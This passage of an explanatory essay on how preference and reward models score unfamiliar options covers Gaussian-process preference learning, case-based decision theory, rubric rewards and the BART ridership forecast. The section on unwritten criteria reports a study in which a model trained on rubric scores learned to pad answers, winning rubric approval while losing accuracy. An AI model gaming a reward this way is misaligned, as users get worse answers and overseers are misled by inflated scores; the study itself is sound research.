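The weighted average needs scores to start from, but feedback often consists of comparisons. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, estimate the scores and extend them to new options in a single model. Before seeing any feedback, the model treats the scores as random numbers with an average of zero. The scores of two options are correlated according to how similar the options are:

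$$K(x, x') = \exp\Big(-\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_j (x_j - x'_j)^2\Big)$$

The number κ controls how fast the correlation fades with distance. The model then assumes that a judge prefers option v to option u with probability

$$P(v \text{ over } u) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(v) - f(u)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where f is the score, σ is the amount of noise in the judgements and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has nearly the same S-shape as the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model. After finding the most probable scores for the judged options, the model predicts the score of a new one as

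$$f(x) = \sum_i \beta_i\, K(x, x_i)$$

Each comparison raises the winner's β and lowers the loser's by the same amount, which is larger if the result is surprising given the fitted scores. A new option therefore scores well if it resembles winners and badly if it resembles losers.

Suppose κ is 0.1, length is in hundreds of words, and the fitted scores of A, B and C are −1, 0 and 1. (The differences are the same as before, but the model centres the scores on zero.) The prediction is then 1.16 × [K(x, C) − K(x, A)]. The next table adds one point to each of these predictions so that all three rules use the original scale. It also includes an even longer reply.

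| New reply | Nearest neighbour | Weighted average | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 facts, 300 words | 0 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 14 facts, 500 words | 2 | 1.96 | 1.16 |
| 20 facts, 700 words | 2 | 1.96 | 1.00 |

Far from the data, every K is close to zero, so the predicted score returns to the default, which in this example equals the score of B. The reply with 20 facts gets this score, but so would 5,000 words of gibberish, and both would rank above A, which judges have seen. The model's variance for such options also returns to the value it had before any feedback, so a user who looks only at the score misses how uncertain the prediction is.

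The zero average is a convention that later work has kept. *DT-PBO* (2025), on finding options a person likes by asking for comparisons, calls it the usual choice in preference learning, and *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) also uses it. An analyst could choose a lower default so that the model gives unfamiliar options lower scores.

Chu and Ghahramani's method can also give each attribute its own κ and estimate all of them from the comparisons. The estimation fails with A, B and C for the same reason as before. Computing time also grows with the cube of the number of distinct options, so ten times as many options take about a thousand times as long.

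### Case-based decision theory

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a similar rule for decisions in *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995). A person remembers past cases, each consisting of a problem q, an act a and a result r. When a new problem p comes up, the value of an act is

$$U(a) = \sum_{(q,a,r)} s(p, q)\, u(r)$$

The sum covers the cases where the person chose that act, and s measures how similar the old problem is to the new one. The utility u is zero at the *aspiration level*, a result that leaves the person neither happy nor sad.

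If the person has never tried an act, the sum is empty and the act's value is zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, admit that this is not very plausible. Under this rule, someone looking for a house would value one in a neighbourhood where she used to live the same as one in a neighbourhood she has never seen. They therefore let the similarity function s compare pairs of problems and acts, so that experience with one act counts towards similar acts. In one of their examples, a driver who keeps left in New York is doing something similar to one who keeps right in London. A reward model likewise must consider prompt and response together, because a good answer to one question can be a bad answer to another.

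Because the rule uses a sum and not an average, the aspiration level affects the ranking of new options. In the example, with the same similarities and the original scores of 0, 1 and 2, the 1997 version gives the padded reply 0.047 and the long reply 0.004. The padded reply wins because it is closer to the judged replies, all of which count as neutral or better. If the aspiration level is set to B's score, the scores become −1, 0 and 1. The padded reply then gets −0.133 and the long reply 0.002, so the order reverses. In general, a person will favour familiar acts if all their past results exceeded the aspiration level, and unfamiliar acts if all of them fell short.

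This is a reasonable account of how satisfied and dissatisfied people behave, but it is awkward for scores learned from comparisons because the comparisons do not determine where zero is.

### The similarity inside a reward model

Nobody writes down a measure of distance for a reward model. The model inherits one from the language model it started as, in the form of the hidden representation h. Razin and colleagues derive how one training step on a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ changes an explicit model's score for an unseen response:

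$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{y^+} - h_{y^-} \big\rangle$$

Here η is the step size and g is the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong answer. The angle brackets mean we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results, which gives a large number if the lists point in similar directions. The derivation assumes that training changes only the final scoring layer, not the representation.

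This is close to the Gaussian-process formula, and both give extra weight to comparisons that the model gets wrong. But here the similarity need not fall to zero for unfamiliar text, so the model does not necessarily return to a neutral default.

An implicit model computes scores from the probabilities of words, and training it to prefer a response can lower the score of a paraphrase. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, so if training makes "great" more likely at some point in a sentence, other words that would fit there, such as "excellent", tend to become less likely. Similarly, making one wording of a bad idea less likely can raise the score of another wording.

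In a simplified case with one-word responses and a fixed representation, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model never does better than guessing on pairs of words absent from its training data, however well the representation captures meaning. An explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the representation separates good words from bad ones.

Implicit models failed almost completely on paraphrases of eight handwritten sentences, but that was an extreme case. Razin and colleagues also trained both kinds of model from six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on two larger datasets, one of chat and one of mathematics. To change the wording of the chat responses but not their meaning, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase them or translate them into French or Spanish. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each kind of model ranked correctly.

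| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat responses | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New responses from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The clearest result is in the fifth row, where the subject is the same but the form of the answers is different. The explicit models were almost perfect there, and the implicit ones were close to guessing. In the third row the implicit models did better, and Razin and colleagues leave open why. In the last row, both kinds of model were close to guessing, so what they had learned about good mathematics did not help them judge chat and code.

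Another explanation some researchers had suggested for the gap is that an implicit model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues found that a model can recognise good responses without being able to write them. They used a puzzle in which the correct response is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Implicit models recognised correct routes in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, slightly more than the 98.0 per cent for explicit models, but could not write any correct routes.

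### What pretraining supplies where feedback is silent

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten published reward models on the "greatest thing ever" question, including the two that favoured "Love" and "Freedom". The models built on Llama 3 each scored about 128,000 possible answers, and those built on Gemma each scored about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. Judges have almost certainly never considered most of these answers.

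Many of the scores seem to result from association. One Llama-based model ranked "homosexuals" second from the bottom of its whole vocabulary, below "jihadists". Christian and colleagues think that such words probably appeared disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training examples. If so, the subtraction in Razin and colleagues' formula would explain the low scores, since a word that often occurs in rejected responses loses points even if it had nothing to do with the rejection. A Gemma-based model gave "pathologist" −9.25, almost the same as "killers" at −9.31. Judges probably had nothing against pathologists, so I suspect the word scored low because it is close to words about death.

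The models also tended to score common words higher, in eight of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question and in seven for the "worst thing" question. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of this. After the team controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in five models for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The team suggests that the pretrained model's word probabilities affect the scores. A few answers, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both questions.

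In the 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues traced the difference between Llama's preference for words about agency and Gemma's for words about communion back to the original language models. Before any preference training, Llama gave relatively more probability to agency words when naming the greatest thing ever, and Gemma to communion words. They then calculated what reward would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. Out of 85,517 word-pieces, "Freedom" had the highest reward and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" had a higher reward than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

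So pretraining supplies something like the default score as well as the measure of distance. More feedback can weaken this default, but the amount needed seems to depend on the training method. One published pair of reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, still showed a wide gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers used a method meant to preserve the original model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

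A developer can also try to improve the representation before using any preferences. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, first trained a language model to write pairs of responses to a prompt, without being told which was better. They then trained it on labelled pairs to answer "A" or "B" according to which response people preferred. The score is the probability of that verdict, whereas an implicit reward model bases its score on the probability of the response's own words. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way was 11.0 percentage points more accurate on the RewardBench benchmark than an ordinary explicit reward model, and 5.1 points more accurate than a model trained only to give verdicts. The team also changed the second stage to discourage overconfident verdicts, so the 5.1 points are not due to the first stage alone.

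### Where the rule works and how it fails

Similarity predicts a new option's value well if there are judged options near it and if options that are close together have similar values. Gilboa and colleagues expect reasonable predictions when there are many evenly scattered observations and the relationship changes smoothly. Having judged options near every new one gets harder as the number of attributes grows. Covering every combination of two attributes at ten levels each takes 100 judged options, and covering six attributes takes a million. A reward model's representation has far more dimensions than that, so the model depends heavily on pretraining having placed responses of similar value close together.

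One sign of failure is that paraphrases get different scores. The explicit models' accuracy on chat fell from 75 to 67 per cent when only the wording or language was meant to change, although some translations may also have altered the quality of the responses. Developers can check for this without new feedback by rewording judged responses and seeing whether the scores change.

A harmful option that reads like a good one is harder to catch. If the distance measures only differences in facts and length, the version of C that runs a command gets C's score of 2. A reward model that takes the command as input may do better, but only if its representation separates harmful commands from harmless ones and the feedback has taught it which to prefer. Otherwise, every comparison in which a clear, well-organised answer beat a sloppy one raises the response's score. That score will also stay stable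 when the response is reworded and be consistent with its neighbours' scores, so the paraphrase test will not reveal the problem, and someone has to notice the command and judge it.

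## Scoring a new option by its attributes

Attribute-based extrapolation estimates from the feedback how much each attribute is worth, then scores a new option by adding up the values of its attributes. A homeowner uses it when she prices a house unlike any that has sold nearby by adding a set amount for each bedroom and another for a garden.

Lancaster (1966), in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, gave economists a theory of this kind. Lancaster assumed that goods have several characteristics in fixed proportions, and that people's preferences concern those characteristics and not the goods themselves. As Wierenga (1984), in *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model*, points out, this view links directly to the multi-attribute models of consumer research. Marketing researchers estimate such models with *conjoint analysis*, a type of survey in which people judge invented products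 that combine attributes in different ways. In its simplest form, the value of an option x is

$$V(x) = \sum_j w_j\, x_j$$

where x_j is the amount of attribute j and w_j is its learned weight.

Once the weights are known, the rule can score a new combination immediately. It also needs far less feedback than a similarity rule. Six attributes with ten levels each make a million combinations, but an additive rule has only 54 values to estimate, even if every level has its own value (nine per attribute, because one level serves as the baseline).

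### The weights that fit A, B and C

Let w_f be the value of one correct fact and w_l the value of 100 words. Each step from A to B to C adds 3 facts, 100 words and one point, so the weights have to satisfy

$$3w_f + w_l = 1$$

and any pair that does so fits the feedback perfectly. That is why the padded reply's score was open earlier: it is 2w_l, or anything from 0 to 2 if neither weight is negative. The long reply has 12 more facts and 400 more words than A. It scores 12w_f + 4w_l, which is 4 whatever the weights are.

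| New reply | Average weighted by similarity | Sum of attribute values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 facts, 300 words | 0.26 or 2.00, depending on the unit of length | 0 to 2 |
| 14 facts, 500 words | about 2 | 4 |
| 20 facts, 700 words | about 2 | 6 |

So a definite score does not mean that an option is close to the judged ones. The long reply has a definite score even though it is far outside the judged range, while the padded reply's score is undetermined even though it is within the range on both attributes. But the long reply's score of 4 depends on value continuing to rise in a straight line. A rule under which facts beyond 8 and words beyond 300 add nothing fits A, B and C just as well, and it gives the long reply a score of 2.

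Software will still return a single score for the padded reply. Many programs penalise large weights and so pick the pair with the smallest sum of squares. Training that starts from zero and adjusts the weights in small steps reaches the same pair here, because every comparison among A, B and C moves the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1. That pair is w_f = 0.3 and w_l = 0.1, which gives the padded reply a score of 0.2. If the analyst measures length in single words, the ratio becomes 3 to 100, each word is worth about 0.01 and the padded reply scores about 2. The unit of length matters as much here as it did for the similarity rule.

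One more comparison would separate the value of facts from the value of words. Suppose judges compare B with a reply that has the same 5 facts in 300 words, and 55 per cent prefer B. The extra 100 words then lower the score by 0.2 points, so w_l is −0.2, w_f is 0.4, and the padded reply scores −0.4, lower than any reply the judges have seen.

### Surveys that vary attributes independently

Ordinary choices rarely include such comparisons. In *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles*, Brownstone, Bunch and Train (1999) note that attributes in real markets often vary little and move together, and that estimates from car purchases are often unstable and can have the wrong sign.

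A survey can break these links, because the analyst decides what people see. The smallest useful design has four replies, which give either 2 or 8 facts in either 100 or 300 words. The analyst can then measure the value of 6 extra facts at each length, and the value of 200 extra words at each number of facts. If the two measurements of either value differ by more than chance would explain, the attributes interact and a plain sum is wrong.

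Brownstone and colleagues describe how this worked in the survey of Californian households that Brownstone and Train had used earlier. A computer filled in each question from a randomly chosen row of an experimental design matrix, a table of which attribute levels appear together. One version offered an electric vehicle with a range of 80 miles for $21,000, a natural-gas vehicle with a range of 120 miles for $19,000 and a methanol vehicle with a range of 300 miles for $23,000. It also listed several other attributes, including refuelling time, top speed and emissions. Most attributes had up to four levels, so the analysts could check whether value rose in a straight line with each attribute. Respondents were told to assume that the vehicles were the same in anything not listed, such as safety.

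The attributes were still not fully independent. The designers expected electric vehicles to have shorter ranges than petrol ones and chose the possible levels separately for each fuel. The answers therefore probably contain little information about an electric car with the range of a petrol car.

The survey's larger weakness is that nobody had to pay for the vehicle they picked. People may choose a zero-emission car in a survey to signal support for cleaner air and then not buy one. Brownstone and colleagues found that models fitted to the survey alone gave implausible forecasts. They combined the survey with data on 607 actual purchases, which gave better information about the body types people buy and about how strongly differences in value affect real choices. They still needed the survey to estimate how much people value attributes that no car on the market had.

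### Named qualities and written rubrics

An ordinary reward model returns a single number. *Open Rubric System* (2026) notes that this can hide the criterion behind a judgement. Some developers instead train models such as ArmoRM to score several named qualities separately and then combine the scores. Others write the attributes as a *rubric*, a checklist in ordinary language, and have a language model check each response against it.

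Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such checklists to train a language model on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote between 7 and 20 criteria. The score of a response is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The team set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. This is Lancaster's rule, except that the weights come from the designer's opinion and not from feedback.

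The baseline was a language model that rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Training with rubrics improved on it, in relative terms, by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, and by 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more persuasive, because HealthBench itself grades with rubrics. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

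The best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single overall rating, rather than from the formula. Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weights may be brittle, though they are easier to interpret.

Feedback can also supply the weights. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, had a language model look at pairs of responses that people had already compared and propose criteria that would tell the better one from the worse. This produced a bank of about a thousand criteria. For a new prompt, a small network selects the relevant ones, and the system computes

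$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i$$

where α_i(x) is the relevance of criterion i to prompt x, w_i is its learned weight, and z_i is a judge's verdict on which of the two responses does better on it. A positive F favours the first response.

The learned rubrics were tested on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs that its designers chose because superficial features often mislead judges. With the same language model as judge each time, accuracy was 55.2 per cent with no rubric, 59.0 per cent with rubrics the judge wrote for itself, 82.8 per cent with the learned rubrics and 83.1 per cent with rubrics people wrote for each prompt. Giving the selected criteria equal weights reduced the learned rubrics' accuracy from 82.8 to 64.3 per cent.

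A leading single-score reward model scored 61.0 per cent on the same pairs. On three general benchmarks the order reversed, with the single-score model averaging 90.3 per cent and the learned rubrics 87.2. The judge averaged 87.0 there without a rubric, so the rubrics added almost nothing on pairs that were not selected to be misleading.

### Reward models that reason before scoring

A reward model can also write its own criteria and discuss each response before giving a score. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, compared this approach with a single-score model, using the same 4-billion-parameter language model and training data for both. They also built a hybrid in which one model writes the reasoning and a second reads it and produces a number. They trained the first model to write reasoning that made the second model's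 ranking more accurate.

| Test | Single score | Written reasoning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar material (rank agreement, 1 is perfect) | 0.673 | 0.588 | 0.712 |
| RM-Bench (per cent correct) | 75.7 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| RM-Bench, pairs where style misleads most | 61.6 | 75.9 | 81.3 |
| PPE Correctness (per cent correct) | 65.8 | 64.0 | 72.1 |

The single-score model did better on material like its training data, and the reasoning model did better on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model notices small differences in content. On PPE Correctness, a set of hard problems with checkable answers, the reasoning model did slightly worse than the single-score model, and its accuracy was lower than before training (67.2 per cent). The hybrid had the best overall result on all three tests. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

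Part of the reasoning model's advantage on unfamiliar material may come from reading both responses together, rather than from its explicit criteria. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the reasoning model read both responses together, while the single-score model read one at a time. In their earlier work on GRAM, Wang and colleagues compared a single-score model with one that read both responses and was trained only to give a verdict, without written reasoning or a list of attributes. The single-score model did better on familiar material, by 69.3 to 66.8 per cent, but the verdict model did better on two unfamiliar benchmarks, by 80.0 to 74.1 per cent and 80.3 to 76.0 per cent.

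Single-score models do better on other tests. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, wrote four responses to each task in different styles, then wrote prompts that only one of the four suited. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation suited to a workshop for teenagers. Single-score models led, but the best of them chose correctly in only 70 per cent of pairs and 49 per cent of sets of four. Many of the other models were general language models not trained as judges, so the comparison was uneven.

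Model size also affects accuracy. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 64.3 per cent over three benchmarks, behind even the weaker single-score models. But a single-score model with 70 billion parameters reached 95.1 per cent on RewardBench and only 70.9 per cent on RM-Bench, so high accuracy on one benchmark is weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar responses.

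### Attributes that always occurred together

Facts and words are linked exactly in A, B and C, but in practice the link between two attributes is usually strong but imperfect, and the model then gives some weight to both. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), if preferred responses often share a polite tone or a lot of detail, a model trained with Bradley-Terry may raise the value of those features everywhere, including for prompts where they don't matter.

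More flexible models have the same problem, and it can be harder to notice because they predict familiar choices so well. In *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined models that are trained on many tables of data and then applied to a new one. They used travel choices from a sample of real trips in London and from a Swiss survey about cars, ordinary trains and the Swissmetro, a proposed rail system. They raised the cost of one option by 1 per cent of its observed range and checked whether the predicted probability of choosing that option fell.

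| | Swiss survey: logit | Swiss survey: Mitra | London: logit | London: Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly (per cent) | 63.7 | 77.7 | 69.8 | 74.2 |
| Higher cost lowers predicted choice (per cent of cases) | 100 | 90.3 | 100 | 50.8 |

Mitra, the only flexible model given the price test, was more accurate on both datasets. But in nearly half of the London cases, a higher price left the predicted probability unchanged or raised it. The team suggests that people who take expensive trips tend to be wealthier and to strongly prefer a particular mode, so the model associates a high cost with being chosen. In the Swiss data, Mitra's predictions implied that an hour of travel time was worth 0.30 francs. The logit model's estimate was 79.70 francs, and an earlier study of the same survey had found 71.10.

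The logit has a perfect record on price because the team forced its cost coefficient to be negative. This constraint guarantees the direction of the response to price, but not its size. In London, the logit's estimate for the value of an hour on public transport was £1.76, below the £5 to £20 that the team cites as normal for commuters. The team attributes the low figure to the shortness of the trips.

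These were tiny changes in the price of existing options, mostly within the range of the data. If a model cannot predict the direction of their effect, a planner has little reason to trust its forecast for a new fare or a new line.

### Interactions left out of the sum

A sum lets a strength on one attribute make up for any weakness on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response can therefore miss a critical criterion and make up the loss by meeting easier ones. Suppose a medical rubric has one essential criterion, a warning about a dangerous dose, along with two important criteria and two optional ones. With Gunjal and colleagues' weights, the maximum score is 1.0 + 1.4 + 0.6 = 3.0. A response that omits the warning but meets every other criterion scores 2.0/3.0, or 0.67. A response that includes the warning but meets only one important criterion scores lower,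 at 1.7/3.0, or 0.57.

One way to account for interactions between criteria is to group them so that a response earns credit only if it meets every criterion in the group. Another is to add a term for each pair of criteria, but 20 criteria make 190 pairs, and feedback has to include enough combinations to estimate all the terms. A judge who reads the whole rubric and gives one rating can account for interactions without these terms, which may be why that method worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. However, nobody can see exactly how the judge combined the criteria.

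### Trends that level off

A straight-line rule keeps adding points as an attribute increases, even when there is more of it than readers will tolerate. If the feedback includes several levels of the attribute, the analyst can fit a curve instead, but the curve is reliable only over the range that people judged.

In a 1997 psychology study of how people handle the same problem, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel taught people a relation between two quantities using examples from the middle of a range, then asked for predictions outside it. People continued the trend beyond the answers they had learned, which a rule that only averages past answers cannot do, but their predictions did not match the true curves exactly. The researchers proposed that people recall the nearest example they know and continue from it along a straight line through its neighbours. This combines the two rules by using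 similarity to choose the starting point and the local slope to extend the trend.

Later researchers disagreed about the details. Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke argued in 2004 that people learn several straight-line rules and choose between them according to the situation. In 2009 Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues showed that learning a rule and judging by similarity can be two descriptions of the same calculation, and they modelled human learning with a Gaussian process that included both. People in these experiments predicted quantities rather than expressing preferences. The results show how judges might guess at an unfamiliar option, but are not evidence that its value really follows a straight line.

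### Criteria that nobody wrote down

A rubric gives no credit or penalty for anything it leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical questions, using rubric scores as the reward and a fairly accurate language model as the grader. Three stronger models then compared its answers with those of the original model. These judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent when they judged overall quality without them.

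On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely reason in the rubrics: 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6 per cent depended on the answer being true or leaving something out. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. The link between the rubrics' content and the decline is only a correlation, and language models did all the judging, but the result is what we would expect from a score that adds up facts and does not penalise padding.

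Learned rubrics also have gaps. In one test by Sun and colleagues, a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement. The system ranked four bullet points of advice above a rewrite because its criteria rewarded clear structure and none measured whether the response had done the task.

### Using both rules

Similarity works well close to the judged options, where it can pick up patterns that nobody listed as attributes. Adding up attribute values is more useful for a new combination or a changed price, provided that the feedback lets us tell the attributes' effects apart and those effects are additive. In Wang, Sun and colleagues' results, Mitra, which predicts a new case by referring to recorded ones, was better at predicting who chose what, while the logit was better at predicting the direction in which a price change would move people.

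A natural compromise is to use the sum for the general trend and correct it where feedback on similar options differs from it. The correction can be large for options close to the judged ones, but it shrinks with distance until the sum determines the score.

Wang, Sun and colleagues built such a system. They first fitted an ordinary logit with negative coefficients for cost and time, then froze those coefficients and trained a correction that used the flexible model's predicted probabilities. The order matters because when they trained everything together, the correction absorbed most of the information and the cost and time coefficients shrank towards zero. The combined model predicted 76.6 per cent of the Swiss choices correctly, almost as many as Mitra alone, and about 72 per cent of the London ones. The correction stays fixed when the price changes, so a higher price always lowers the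 predicted share.

Many reward models mix the rules less visibly. The learned rubrics add up weighted criteria, but a network selects those criteria based on the words in the prompt, so similar prompts tend to get similar rubrics. If the network selects the wrong criteria for an unusual prompt, good weights won't help. In the hybrid by Lee and colleagues, the written reasoning names qualities of each response, and the final score is a weighted sum of hidden numbers, as in an ordinary reward model.

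The travel hybrid cannot correct its forecast for a mode of travel that nobody has yet been offered. Its correction uses the flexible model's probability for each mode, and that model can assign probabilities only to modes in its data. The forecast for a new mode therefore depends on the weighted sum alone.

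## When the new option has an attribute no earlier option had

If no judged option had a particular attribute, a forecaster who adds up attribute values has to get that attribute's weight from a source other than the feedback. The classic example is the forecast for the BART railway in San Francisco.

### The BART forecast

Around 1970, planners mostly relied on gravity models, which predict the number of trips between two zones from the size of the zones and the travel time between them. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls that the official forecast gave BART about 15 per cent of work trips and was loosely based on gravity calculations, "with a dollop of BART boosterism". McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972, interviewed a larger sample in 1973 and returned to the same people in 1975, when BART was running. Their models predicted that BART would carry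 6.3 per cent of work trips, and it carried 6.2 per cent. BART's own forecast of total ridership was much less accurate. According to Access Magazine, the forecast for 1975 was 258,500 riders, and the actual number was 131,400.

McFadden adds that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and so underestimated the importance of reaching stations by car or bus. They also overestimated how many people would still take the bus.

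*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) describes one pre-BART model, a logit model fitted to the choices of 771 workers who could drive alone, share a car, walk to a bus or drive to a bus. Train then used the model to predict the choices of a second sample, taken after BART opened. People in this sample had three more options, since they could also take BART and get to the station on foot, by bus or by car. Train relied on IIA to add these options to the model.

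| Way of getting to work | Predicted (%) | Actual (%) | Predicted, without BART on foot (%) | Actual, without BART on foot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.19 | 59.53 | 55.84 | 59.90 |
| Sharing a car | 20.95 | 21.57 | 22.89 | 21.71 |
| Bus, on foot | 11.37 | 10.71 | 12.51 | 10.78 |
| Bus, by car | 2.20 | 1.42 | 2.41 | 1.43 |
| BART, on foot | 7.53 | 0.63 | – | – |
| BART, by bus | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
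| BART, by car | 3.94 | 5.20 | 5.29 | 5.23 |

The largest error was for people who walk to BART. The model predicted a share of 7.53 per cent, or 48 people in a sample of about 635, but the actual share was 0.63 per cent, or four people. Largely because of this error, the model predicted a share of 25.9 per cent for public transport as a whole, 37 per cent above the actual 18.9 per cent.

The last two columns leave out BART on foot and the four people who used it. The two remaining BART rows add up to 6.3 per cent predicted and 6.2 per cent actual. McFadden reports the same totals, and his shares for driving alone, sharing a car and taking the bus also match these columns. His article does not mention leaving anything out, but the famous result appears to be the one Train got after removing the option the model predicted worst. Before BART opened, nobody could have known which option to remove.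 With all three BART options included, the model predicted a 12.3 per cent share for BART, and the actual share was 6.8 per cent.

Agreement to a tenth of a percentage point would be partly luck. The actual figure of 6.2 per cent represents 39 people, so sampling error alone could move it by almost two points in either direction.

### Why the model sent too many people to BART on foot

Train first considered IIA, which could have inflated the forecast for public transport as it does in the red bus example. To check, Train fitted two models without IIA, in which people first choose between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then a particular service. One model valued public transport at the level of the service the person was most likely to use. The other combined the values of all the available services, as a nested logit does. The two models overpredicted public transport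 by 35 and 22 per cent respectively, compared with 37 per cent for the plain logit. Train concludes that IIA was not a primary cause, though it may have contributed. But the second model removed about two fifths of the excess, so the contribution may not have been small.

The next suspect was the part of BART's value that the model did not measure. The model gave each way of travelling a value of the form

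$$V_j = c_j + \sum_k w_k x_{jk}$$

where the attributes x include cost, riding time, walking time and waiting time. The constant c_j stands for the average effect of everything else, such as comfort or the risk of crime. Choices made before 1973 contain no information about BART's constants, so Train borrowed them from the bus. Driving to BART got the constant for driving to a bus, which was −5.49. Walking to BART and taking a bus to BART both got the constant for walking to a bus, which was zero because the model measured the other constants relative to it.

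Train then fitted the same kind of model to choices made after the opening. The constant for walking to BART came out significantly below zero, so something the model did not measure made this option less attractive than walking to a bus. A rough calculation for an average commuter suggests how much less. To bring the predicted share down from 7.53 to 0.63 per cent, the constant would have to be

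$$\ln\frac{0.0063}{0.9937} - \ln\frac{0.0753}{0.9247} \approx -2.6$$

The model deducted 0.0689 points for each minute of walking, so this is equivalent to about 37 extra minutes on foot per round trip.

The other two borrowed constants did not cause this problem. Once Train removed the option of walking to BART, the predicted shares for reaching BART by car and by bus were both within about 0.1 percentage points of the actual shares. So borrowing can work, but the choices made before BART did not show which of the three constants would fail.

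Train also tested whether people valued the same attribute differently on the two services. For example, a minute on a BART train might be less unpleasant than a minute on a bus, and the walk to a station might be worse than the walk to a bus stop because it often crosses a car park. The tests found no significant differences for riding time, walking time, waiting for a transfer or the interval between services. They may have missed real differences, since only 43 people in the validation sample used BART.

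Some of the remaining errors probably came from bad data. Researchers had based their description of the 1975 transport system on a computer simulation of the system planners expected in 1980. They removed bus lines that did not exist yet but forgot to lengthen the walks to the remaining stops. The average walk to a bus was 1.78 times as long in the earlier sample as in the later one, although the bus system had hardly changed. Walks that are too short make the bus look too attractive, and the model did overpredict bus use. The walking times to BART were more accurate because the planners knew where the stations would be. Train called the whole diagnosis tentative and planned to repeat the tests with times calculated by hand.

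### A fresh bonus for every new product

A forecaster who uses an old option's constant for the new one assumes that the two options' unmeasured qualities are the same on average. The separate random draws in a logit model introduce the opposite assumption, that every new option has unmeasured qualities unlike those of any other.

This makes new products look valuable even if they add nothing. If J options all have the same measured value V, the best of them is worth, on average,

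$$V + \ln J$$

to each person, apart from a constant that is the same for any J. A second identical option therefore adds 0.69 points, a tenth adds 0.11, and the total keeps growing for as long as new products arrive.

In a logit model, two randomly chosen products are as far apart in their unmeasured qualities in a market of fifty products as in a market of two. Ackerberg and Rysman (2002), in *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete Choice Models*, argue that this is unrealistic because products should get closer together as a market fills up. They compare products to shops spread evenly along a street. Two shops, one at each end, are the full length of the street apart. With three shops, the average distance between two randomly chosen shops is two thirds of the street, and with five it is half. The logit model is therefore likely to overstate what consumers gain from a new product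 and to understate how readily people in crowded markets switch when a price rises. Nested and mixed logit models have the same weakness, although it matters less if the recorded attributes explain most of people's choices.

They propose two repairs, both using data from markets with different numbers of products to estimate how fast the market fills up. The first adds a term to each product's value that can fall as the number of products grows. They justify it by describing shops with limited shelf space, where new products displace old ones. The second shrinks the random term in markets with more products, on the assumption that later products differ from existing ones in ways people care less about. The choice of model can matter a great deal. Bajari and Benkard (2003), in *Discrete Choice Models as Structural Models of Demand*, report that in Ackerberg and Rysman's study of phone books,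 the best number of competing books was more than ten under a logit model and five under a more general one.

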